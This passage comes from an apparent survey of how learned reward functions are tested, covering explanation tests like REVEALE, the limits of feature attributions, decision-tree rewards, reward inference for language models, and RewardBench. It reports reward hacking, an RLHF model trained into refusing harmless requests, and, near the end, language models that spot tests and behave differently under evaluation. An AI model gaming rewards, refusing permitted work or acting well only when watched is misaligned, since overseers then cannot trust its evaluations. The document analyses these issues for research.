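| (−2, −1), as intended | 0.049 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The ranking loss is the same for all four, so training on rankings can't distinguish them. After one choice, the explanation loss clearly penalizes ignoring dogs, but it is equally low for ignoring pedestrians and for the explanation the tester preferred, and higher for the intended weights. The second choice corrects this. A choice between two explanations shows only which is better, and moving away from the worse one can take the network past the intended reward.

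The explanation loss, L_E, can also adjust weights that the rankings never affect. If the input for lava is always zero in the data, the ranking loss never changes the weights attached to it, so the network's response to lava depends on their random initial values. The gradient at a recorded state still has an entry for lava, which L_E can change by adjusting those weights.

If the ranked trajectories all have the same length, adding a constant to the reward in every state changes neither loss, because it doesn't alter the trajectories' order or any of the three attributions. The agent states its reward at each test state, so a tester might notice that the number is wrong, but the stored feedback contains only attributions. As with rankings, the constant matters in tasks where the agent can influence how long a run lasts.

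The network version is faster but drops the strict conditions. A wrong answer from the tester now raises the loss of the intended reward instead of excluding it, which probably helps when the testers are real people. But a network with a low total loss may still violate some of the feedback, so the first proposition no longer applies.

The workshop version gets nearly the same loss by raising the probability of the feedback to the power λ, which becomes a factor in the logarithm. It also notes that training requires the derivative of the explanation, which is a second derivative when the explanation is a gradient. Libraries such as JAX can calculate this automatically.

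### Other explanations to ask for

Feature attributions require features that people understand. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead shows people an alternative trajectory and its reward. In its example, a car drives in a straight line and receives +4, and the user sees a different route that would have received +2. The user forms a hypothesis from such pairs about what the reward function favours. A trip with a lone dog would make the error in (−3, 0) obvious, since failing to stop would not lower the reward. But the program can't generate such a trip in a simulator where every dog appears with its owner.

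In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues plan to use explanations in ordinary language, which more people could judge. A written explanation may misdescribe the reward function, unlike a gradient, which the program calculates from the function itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks for this when explaining why a reward model prefers one text to another. It adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring text, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

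People can also respond to an explanation with new behaviour instead of a verdict. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations. The researchers compared this with showing people a run of the robot's behaviour and with giving no guidance. Only naming the features led to demonstrations that improved the learned reward on average, provided the learner also accounted for how reliable each demonstration was. People who watched a run often misidentified the feature the robot was unsure about.

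However, when the robot named some features, participants' demonstrations varied more on the others, apparently because participants paid less attention to them. If a robot is confident but wrong about dogs, it won't name them, and the demonstrations may then give it even less information about dogs than unguided ones would.

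## How far can explanation tests be trusted?

The experiments by Mahmud and colleagues suggest that explanation tests can improve a learned reward considerably, but in one case they left the agent much worse off than no explanations at all. The researchers tried REVEALE in five small simulated domains, each with a gap in its training trajectories that leaves the intended reward open:

- **WaterWorld:** The agent should stay out of the water. In training, the water always covers the same squares, so the penalty could belong to the water or to those squares.
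- **DogWalk:** This is the driving example, in which dogs appear only with people in training.
- **LavaLand:** The agent should avoid lava on its way to a goal, but the training data contain no lava.
- **AVNav:** The car should choose roads with few potholes, few accidents and good mobile reception. In training, roads with good reception also tend to have a bad accident record.
- **CoinRush:** The agent should collect coins and avoid enemies. Both have fixed colours in training, but the colours can change in the test.

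The first three domains have linear rewards, and the last two use a four-layer neural network. Each result is an average over 60 random seeds, with a new dataset for each seed. The learner received 128 ranked trajectories and 64 comparisons between explanations for linear rewards, and 1,024 trajectories and 256 comparisons for neural networks. Without explanations, accuracy had already stopped improving at those numbers of trajectories. When Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 2 to 512, accuracy peaked at 64 for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks, although by their halving formula about ten should have been enough.

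The table shows the average true reward the trained agents earned in new environments. "Ranked" means the tester only chose the better of two explanations.

| Domain | No explanations | Ranked gradients | Ranked saliency maps | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
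| CoinRush | 0 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With ranked gradients, the WaterWorld and LavaLand agents earned the optimal reward even in the worst case. In AVNav, gradients closed about two thirds of the gap to the optimum and improved the worst case from −24.0 to −4.7. The CoinRush agents came close to the optimum on average, but their worst case was 17.7, compared with 29.3 when the tester supplied exact gradients. Ranked LIME explanations did about as well as gradients except in AVNav, where they scored −5.07. Mahmud and colleagues think errors spread there because LIME draws on many neighbouring states.

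In DogWalk, saliency maps lowered the average reward from −4.19 to −15.6, probably because they hide the sign of a feature's effect. An agent that gives dogs too little weight will sometimes fail to stop for one, but a large weight with the wrong sign gives an agent an incentive to drive at them. Exact saliency maps led to the same −15.6, so a more knowledgeable tester would not have helped.

Mahmud and colleagues nevertheless conclude that REVEALE with any type of explanation improves on standard IRL, based on how accurately the rewards ranked 2,000 pairs of test trajectories. If that conclusion holds for DogWalk, saliency maps produced a reward that ranked trajectories better but trained a worse policy.

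Another DogWalk result is hard to interpret. With ranked gradients, the agent still ran into a risky state about 11% of the time, and the paper describes the penalty for doing so as large. Yet its average reward was only 0.01 below the optimum. Perhaps even the optimal policy can't avoid some of these encounters.

### A tester who never makes mistakes

Mahmud and colleagues describe no human participants. They call the exact attributions "Oracle-generated", and a program that knew the true reward apparently also chose between explanations. Their workshop paper mentions "human-generated explanations" once but describes no participants either. One of the three researchers, Saisubramanian (2024), wrote in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* that the effect of different types of feedback was still under investigation.

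Real testers would make mistakes, and the linear version of REVEALE permanently excludes any reward that contradicts an answer. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the intended reward survives 64 comparisons only 4% of the time. A similar reward may remain and work well enough, but the experiments don't show how often that would happen. The driver's test reached only 72% accuracy in its pilot with human labels.

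The comparison with standard IRL also favours REVEALE, because its learner gets up to 256 extra answers from a source with access to the intended reward, while the other learners get none. The same number of ranked trips from new environments, some with a lone dog, might have worked just as well.

The experiments also measure how good the reward is after the feedback, not how often a tester approves a wrong reward or rejects an acceptable one. They are therefore better evidence that explanations help people repair a reward than that explanations help people test one.

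### Can people judge a reward explanation?

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward to people. As the number of features grew, participants' workload rose and their understanding of the reward fell. Giving them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which supports REVEALE's use of a number for each feature. But complete information also raised their workload, and simplified summaries were easier to handle when the reward was complex.

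The plan for these experiments, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), suggested showing weights when a reward has a few readable features and showing behaviour when it doesn't. These two kinds of explanation convey different information. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), found that agreement between a person and an agent has two components, the similarity of their features and weights and the similarity of their policies. A tester who approves a list of weights may therefore still misjudge how the agent will act.

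In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people a question close to the one REVEALE's tester has to answer. The researchers trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different reward: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's decisions and chose the goal they thought it was pursuing, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

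| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about these maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. The maps explained the agent's next action, not its reward, so this is indirect evidence about REVEALE. Some participants also said the explanations or the task confused them.

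The reward forecast particularly helped participants recognise the agent trained to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, as Towers and colleagues point out, and a saliency map would not have shown that they were negative.

Septon and colleagues had more success with an explanation that splits an agent's predicted reward by source, such as normal pills and power pills. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), this helped people judge which source mattered more to the agent, and adding videos did not help further. However, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study of 124 people without a background in AI, found that only those given both reward bars and saliency maps understood an agent significantly better than people given no explanation.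 Different situations also called for different explanations.

People's impressions are a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. The split by source improved participants' answers without raising their ratings, and Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how well people felt they understood an explanation. It would therefore be safer to check whether testers can spot known errors in rewards before relying on their approval.

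Participants in the Ms. Pacman study took a median of 14 minutes to answer 16 questions, including time for instructions and ratings. At that pace, 64 comparisons would take almost an hour and 256 almost four hours.

### Does the attribution describe the reward?

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell used gradients and hand-made inputs to find out what reward networks had learned. They note that gradients often pass the basic sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One check replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Several more elaborate attribution methods worked poorly on Michaud and colleagues' reward networks.

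In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners of a grid and 0 otherwise. The network received the states before and after each move. Both are needed to compute the true reward, because the agent covers the block when reaching it. But the gradient showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second state. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they tested this by removing the block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a block in each of the two corners, the output was close to 0 even when the agent reached one of them.

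So the attribution pointed to a real error, but the error did little harm. In a new environment with two goal blocks, a policy trained on this reward performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The policy would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deletes the goal blocks, because the learned reward would lead the agent to that object.

The submarine game Seaquest is a similar example. The network focused most on the on-screen score, which a tester would rightly reject. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 41% as much as one trained on the true reward when the score was visible, and 58% when the researchers removed it from the screen, even though the learned reward had become much noisier. Attribution methods treat all changes in reward as equally important, but many of them, such as a change of scale, don't affect the best policy. A failed explanation test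 therefore reveals a fault in the reward but doesn't show how much it will matter.

### From absent to present

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but lava is either present or absent. Suppose L is 0 without lava and 1 with it, and a network has learned

R(L) = −L + 6 · max(0, L − 0.5)

No recorded state contains lava, so L is 0 in all of them, and the gradient of the reward with respect to L is −1 there. The tester takes this as a penalty for lava and approves the reward function. But the reward rises from 0 to 2 when lava appears, and the rankings don't rule this function out because they only compare trajectories without lava.

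Linear rewards don't have this problem. LavaLand, the clearest test of a feature missing from the training data, has a linear reward, so REVEALE's success there doesn't show that gradients would work as well for a neural network.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider this limitation of gradients well understood. They examine methods that compare the input with a more distant baseline, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods' attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, they prove that such attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing whether increasing a feature raises the output.

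They suggest running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead. In the lava example, the tester sets L to 1 and reads the reward, which is 2. Five on/off features have only 32 combinations, so a program can try them all. With 64 features, switching each one takes 64 runs and switching each pair takes another 2,016, but there are too many combinations to try them all. If the input is an image, someone also has to think of the missing situation and produce a realistic picture of it.

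### Passing a test after training on it

REVEALE reuses the same test states after each round of feedback. If the tester has supplied the correct attribution for a state, the linear version keeps only reward functions that reproduce it, so the next test at that state can't fail. Passing shows that the program applied the correction, but provides no new evidence that the reward is right elsewhere.

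This matters little for linear rewards, provided the correction was right, because one gradient determines the whole reward up to a constant. But a neural network could satisfy the feedback without changing its reward much. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(100D) to a reward raises the gradient for dogs by 1 at D = 0 but never changes the reward by more than 0.01. Nothing suggests that training produces such ripples, but a test that checks only the corrected gradients could not detect them.

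It would help if the tester set some states aside before the first round, gave no feedback on them, and used them only after training had finished. Each retrained version needs new test states, and preferably more of them. Suppose each new version still gives a wrong explanation at 5% of states. One version has a 21% chance of passing all 30 fresh tests, but the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 70%. With 90 tests per round, that chance falls to about 5%.

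Test states held back from a set of recordings can't include situations that the recordings lack, so some tests should use new environments or changed inputs. In the REVEALE evaluation, for example, the agents met situations that appeared in neither the rankings nor the test states. But the researchers scored the agents with the true reward, which someone using REVEALE in practice wouldn't have.

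### Rewards that people can read

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid separate explanations by learning a reward that is itself readable. Their model is a decision tree, which sorts each state through a series of branches until it reaches a leaf with a reward. At each branch, the state goes left with probability

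1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b)))

Here x is the state, the program learns w and b, and β controls how sharp the decision is. During training, the reward is an average over all leaves, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. The reward therefore changes smoothly with w and b, so the program can fit the tree to ranked trajectories with the same loss as T-REX. After training, the program can follow only the most probable path through the tree, which lets a person trace each reward back to a few decisions.

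Kalra and Brown first tried this on CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. In the training data, the pole nearly always falls long before the cart reaches the edge. The learned tree had three branches, which depended mostly on the pole's angle. None of them clearly separated positions on the track from positions off it. The table shows the average score out of 200 for policies trained on three rewards.

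| Reward used for training | Usual start | Start at the edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, most probable path | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Both learned rewards had the same fault, which had no obvious effect from the usual starting position. Kalra and Brown could see it in the tree before training a policy, but they knew the true reward. Someone who didn't might not notice that a condition was missing.

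The tree also worked well on grids of handwritten digits, where each digit's value is its reward. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three branches led to 95% of the best possible return, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. With all ten digits, the figures were 93% and 98%, but the tree was four levels deep and hard to interpret.

For Atari games, Kalra and Brown looked at the frames most likely to go left or right at each branch of the tree. In Breakout, the tree had learned to reward missing bricks but did not appear to detect when the ball hit one. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward for the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because the same flash appears when the player loses a life. The policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. T-REX policies did the same, but its neural network showed no sign of the problem before training.

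Readability reduced performance in Breakout and Beam Rider. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the best tree that followed only its most probable path scored 16.6 and 64.1, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for T-REX. Averaging over all the leaves raised the trees' best scores to 29.3 and 94.9, but the reward no longer came from a single path that a person could follow.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* cites this kind of loss as a reason to explain existing reward functions instead. As a compromise, Kalra and Brown suggest that future work could train a tree to imitate an existing reward network, then inspect the tree. But Michaud and colleagues warn that a simplified copy may not reproduce the network's faults, so approving the tree would not show that the network is safe to use.

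## Can the same checks be applied to language models?

Reward models for language models learn from rankings in much the same way as T-REX. A prompt together with its response corresponds to a trajectory, and the language model that writes the response is the policy. A person or another program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model, a separate network, then learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the canonical formulation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

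A car collects a reward at every step of a trip, whereas a reward model usually scores a whole response at once. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each exchange as a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the response is the action. This removes one source of ambiguity, because there are no transition probabilities that could change between environments, but the reward still has an unknown constant for each prompt.

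### A constant for every prompt

As with two trips, adding the same number to the scores of two responses doesn't change which one the model predicts people will choose. The added number can differ for each prompt, so comparing responses to the same prompt can't show whether a bad answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, prove that nothing else remains open if the data are unlimited and follow the model. Two reward functions then fit equally well exactly when

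R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + f(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and f can be any function of the prompt. This is potential shaping for a one-step task whose starting state is the prompt.

The constant is harmless when a program picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It also doesn't affect which policy is best in ordinary RLHF, because the language model doesn't influence which prompts it receives. It matters when a developer uses the same cut-off for all prompts, for example to block every response that scores below zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that an open reward model gave negative scores to both the chosen and the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, although the chosen ones scored higher on average. A cut-off at zero would probably have blocked many responses that people preferred.

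Longer conversations could also be a problem, because a language model's answer influences what the user writes next. If the developer adds up the scores over several turns, the model could get a higher total by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

Fixing the level takes a different kind of data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two yes-or-no labels to individual responses, one for whether the quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. The model describes the quality of each response as a bell curve, and the two labels determine its centre and width. For example, if a response's quality exceeds 0 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 30%, the curve has a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.55. In the experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models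 or language models acting as judges, so the level was only as trustworthy as those models.

### Inferring the reward behind a trained model

Three recent methods infer a reward from a language model's outputs, without needing access to its reward model. All three collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF, and label the later version's response as the better one. No one ranks the pairs, so the label is a proxy for a ranking, as the noise level is in D-REX. The researchers ran the RLHF themselves with a known reward, so they could check the inferred reward against it.

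Bou and colleagues used six small models with 70 million to one billion parameters. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier, a network that scores how offensive a text is. Before RLHF, between about 12% and 26% of the models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic, and afterwards most models were at 2% or less. The Alignment Auditor then tries to recover the reward from pairs of continuations about 20 tokens (word fragments) long:

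1. Turn each continuation into a list of numbers by averaging the language model's internal states. These numbers are the features, and they stay fixed.
2. Start with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, and fit the weights to the first fifth of the pairs with the Bradley-Terry likelihood.
3. Use the resulting posterior as the prior for the next fifth, and continue for five rounds.
4. Measure where the sampled rewards disagree, and look for shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts.
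5. Take the average reward from the final posterior and use it for RLHF on the original model.

In the tests with Llama-3.2-1B, the posterior narrowed in every round, and Bou and colleagues present this as evidence that the ambiguity shrinks. Narrowing by itself proves little here. When the fit has converged, the variance σ² of each weight obeys

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + c

The number c measures how sharply the loss on the new pairs curves as that weight changes. For a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry loss never curves downwards, so c can't be negative and the variance can't grow. Even contradictory pairs can't widen the posterior in this model, although Bou and colleagues write that widening would indicate conflicting data. The improvement in accuracy over the five rounds is better evidence.

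The shortcut check has a similar limitation. Continuations of prompts with inserted keywords had higher uncertainty, as they should if the reward doesn't rely on those keywords. But those keywords were new, and a shortcut already present in the training pairs, like the dogs that always appear with pedestrians, need not raise the uncertainty. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the method, because under a bell curve over linear weights the variance grows with the size of the features.

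Retraining gave the most informative result. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly, which made the text useless. Rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did, which shows that the method can recover a known reward well enough to reuse it. The experiment doesn't compare the reward with human intent, because the classifier replaces people throughout.

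Bou and colleagues also use an assumption to avoid the separate constant for each prompt. They assume that the reward depends only on the response, so the same text gets the same reward after any prompt, and one cut-off can separate toxic from harmless texts. But the reward then can't distinguish a "yes" in reply to a harmless question from a "yes" in reply to a request for help with a crime.

### Giving more weight to the difficult pairs

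Most pairs are easy, and a reward can rank them correctly for many reasons. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which they call failures. Their reward is the sum of two parts, one fitted to all pairs and one only to the failures. The method requires a larger gap between the two scores on failures than on other pairs. The version that needs no labels first treats the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps as failures, then lowers this share to zero over 100 rounds.

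Patel and colleagues prove that requiring larger gaps shrinks the set of rewards that fit. The driving example suggests this matters less than it sounds. If the recorded pair must have a gap of at least 1, the weights (−0.2, −0.1) are excluded, although they are a scaled-down copy of the intended reward. The weights (−4, 1), which favour driving at lone dogs, have a gap of 3 and remain. For a linear reward, any weights that rank all pairs correctly can be scaled up to meet a larger gap, so requiring one rules out harmful rewards only if something else limits the size of the weights.

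Treating every near tie as an error is also risky. The later version's response may be no better than the earlier one's, in which case the method fits a meaningless difference. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can treat ambiguous cases as errors.

They tested the method on four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each model family. The known reward was again a toxicity classifier. The table shows results for the largest model with the Bradley-Terry form of the loss. The first column of figures is the probability that the inferred reward scores a random preferred text above a random rejected one. The second is a simplified STARC distance between the inferred reward and the classifier's reward, where lower is better.

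| How the method finds failures | Probability of the right order | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them (standard IRL) | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| From toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| From small gaps, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels separates the texts best but is farthest from the known reward. (The paper's text gives this version the lowest distance, but the table contradicts that.) Someone who saw only the classification results would pick the reward that matches the classifier worst.

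In RLHF, the failure-aware reward still did better than the standard one, reducing the share of toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the classifier itself. On 10,000 online comments, it was right in 1,001 cases where standard IRL was wrong, and wrong in 457 cases where standard IRL was right. One of the test sets contains 2,000 comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, so this evaluation includes some human judgement. But it covers only one property of a text, and the inference still targets the classifier.

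### Retraining a policy and comparing the two

Beigi and colleagues go beyond toxicity and use five existing reward models as known rewards, several of which score general helpfulness. Their method rests on a formula for the policy that RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly. If π₀ is the model before RLHF, π_E the model after it, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀, then

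R(x, y) = β log[π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt x

A response that RLHF made more likely must therefore have a high reward. Suppose β = 1, one response's probability rises from 1% to 2%, and another's falls from 2% to 1%. The first response's reward is then 1.39 higher than the second's. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could calculate this difference directly, but IR³ needs only samples of their text.

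For each prompt, the method takes one response from the later model and four from the earlier one, and trains a network to pick out the later model's response. The network gives each response a score, and the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores. With one response from each model, this would be the Bradley-Terry formula. Beigi and colleagues used 50,000 contrastive pairs and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-2.

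The inferred reward agreed with the known one on 85.8% of pairs on average. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward, starting from the same earlier model and using the same settings, and asked GPT-4 to choose between its outputs and those of the original RLHF model. The new policy won 48.0% of the time on average, and between 45.8% and 49.2% for the individual reward models. (The paper's introduction puts every win rate within two points of 50%, which the lowest figure contradicts.)

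A win rate near 50% means that GPT-4 found the two policies about equally good, but they may still behave differently, for example by having different faults. KL divergence measures the difference in behaviour more directly, and is zero when two models give every response the same probability. In a comparison of methods, the model before RLHF had a divergence of 0.046 from the RLHF model, and the policy trained on the inferred reward had a divergence of 0.024. By this measure, that policy closed only about half the gap, though it recovered 94% of the gain in the known reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward, came closer, with a divergence of 0.018 and a win rate of 49.6%.

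IR³ also produces something like the feature attributions in REVEALE. A second network splits the inferred reward into many features, only a few of which are active for any one response. GPT-4o names the suspicious ones after reading the texts that activate them most. In a case where RLHF had made a model too cautious, 19 features stood out, including refusal templates and hedging. Penalising such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

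The researchers needed 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to find these features. The examples reflect a person's judgement of what went wrong, but only for faults that someone has already noticed. The win rate and the agreement on pairs measure only how well IR³ recovers a known reward model. A perfect reconstruction would include all of that model's faults, so someone would still have to compare it with what people want.

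### Benchmarks as a driver's test for reward models

Developers who have the reward model can test it directly on public benchmarks. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model passes an item if it gives the chosen response the higher score, as in a driver's test made from ranked trips.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts and is harder than the original RewardBench because most questions have one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished and come from people's conversations with language models, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers.

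| Domain | Prompts | How the builders decided which response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
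| Ties | 102 | Manual check of questions with several right answers |

The last domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It is also credited if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, RLHF might push a model towards "red" about as strongly as away from mistakes. An ordinary ranked pair can't test this because it has only one right answer.

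The final score is the average over the six domains. The best reward model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. If one wrong answer were enough to fail, as in the driver's test, every reward model would have failed. The benchmark is still used, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). There are also newer benchmarks for special purposes, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge long research reports.

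These benchmarks come closer than the other checks in this section to testing a reward against human intent, because people wrote most of the prompts and checked many of the answers. They mostly test intentions that people agree on, such as getting the facts right. Malik and colleagues chose questions with correct answers over questions of taste.

### Do high scores lead to better policies?

The answer depends on how a developer uses the reward model. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, on tasks that included maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87.

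For RLHF, Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built from a different base model than the policy. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

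The difference is probably partly because RLHF can move further from familiar responses. Picking the best of 16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before. RLHF has no such fixed limit, so it can reach rare responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. This is also why ranking accuracy doesn't bound regret.

Other studies found similar gaps:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.
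- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores don't necessarily produce better chat models. Its reward model with 7 billion parameters rewarded ever longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write down their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the correlation between the share of correct verdicts and the quality of the trained policies was 0.37. It rose to 0.95 for a measure that also takes the reasons into account.

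The last result supports the idea behind explanation tests, that a correct answer means more when the reasons for it are also correct. However, the tested models' verdict scores all fell between 73% and 76%, and in such a narrow range even a useful score can correlate weakly with the outcome.

### Which assumptions survive?

The driver's test relies on a short list of shared features with clear meanings, but a language model's features are hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers. A tester can still ask which of two responses is better, but can't say what the weight on the 412th number ought to be. The tester also needs more questions as the number of features grows. If a linear reward has 1,000 features, fewer than 1,000 ranked pairs always leave at least one combination of weights completely undetermined. Methods like the one in IR³ can give features names, but those names are summaries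 written by another language model and may be wrong.

**The checks assume a reward that can be queried.** This holds for reward models, which return a score for any text, but less well for the language model that RLHF produces. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes preferences under DPO as dissolving into the policy's weights. The formula above can still recover an implied reward, but this requires access to the model before and after training, and an outside tester of a commercial model often has only the later version. The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If it didn't, the implied reward describes what the model learned to do rather than what the developer rewarded.

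A tester can run a reward model directly, as with robots. To find out whether a language model's statements about its own preferences are true, the tester has to compare them with its behaviour. That check works only if the model behaves during the test as it does elsewhere.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this isn't safe to assume. They report that advanced language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that this can change how they behave. In terms of the driving example, "this is a test" is a feature of every test question and no real one. A policy that behaves well only when that feature is present will answer every test question correctly, so adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

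A grid-world agent can't tell a test from real use if nothing in its input marks the test, but a language model may be able to tell from the style of the prompt. Testers can make this harder by using prompts from real conversations, as RewardBench 2 does for a different reason, or by checking a sample of the model's responses to actual users. The three inference methods don't ask the model about itself, which removes one obvious sign of a test. But if all its responses come from artificial prompts, the inferred reward may describe only how the model behaves in tests.
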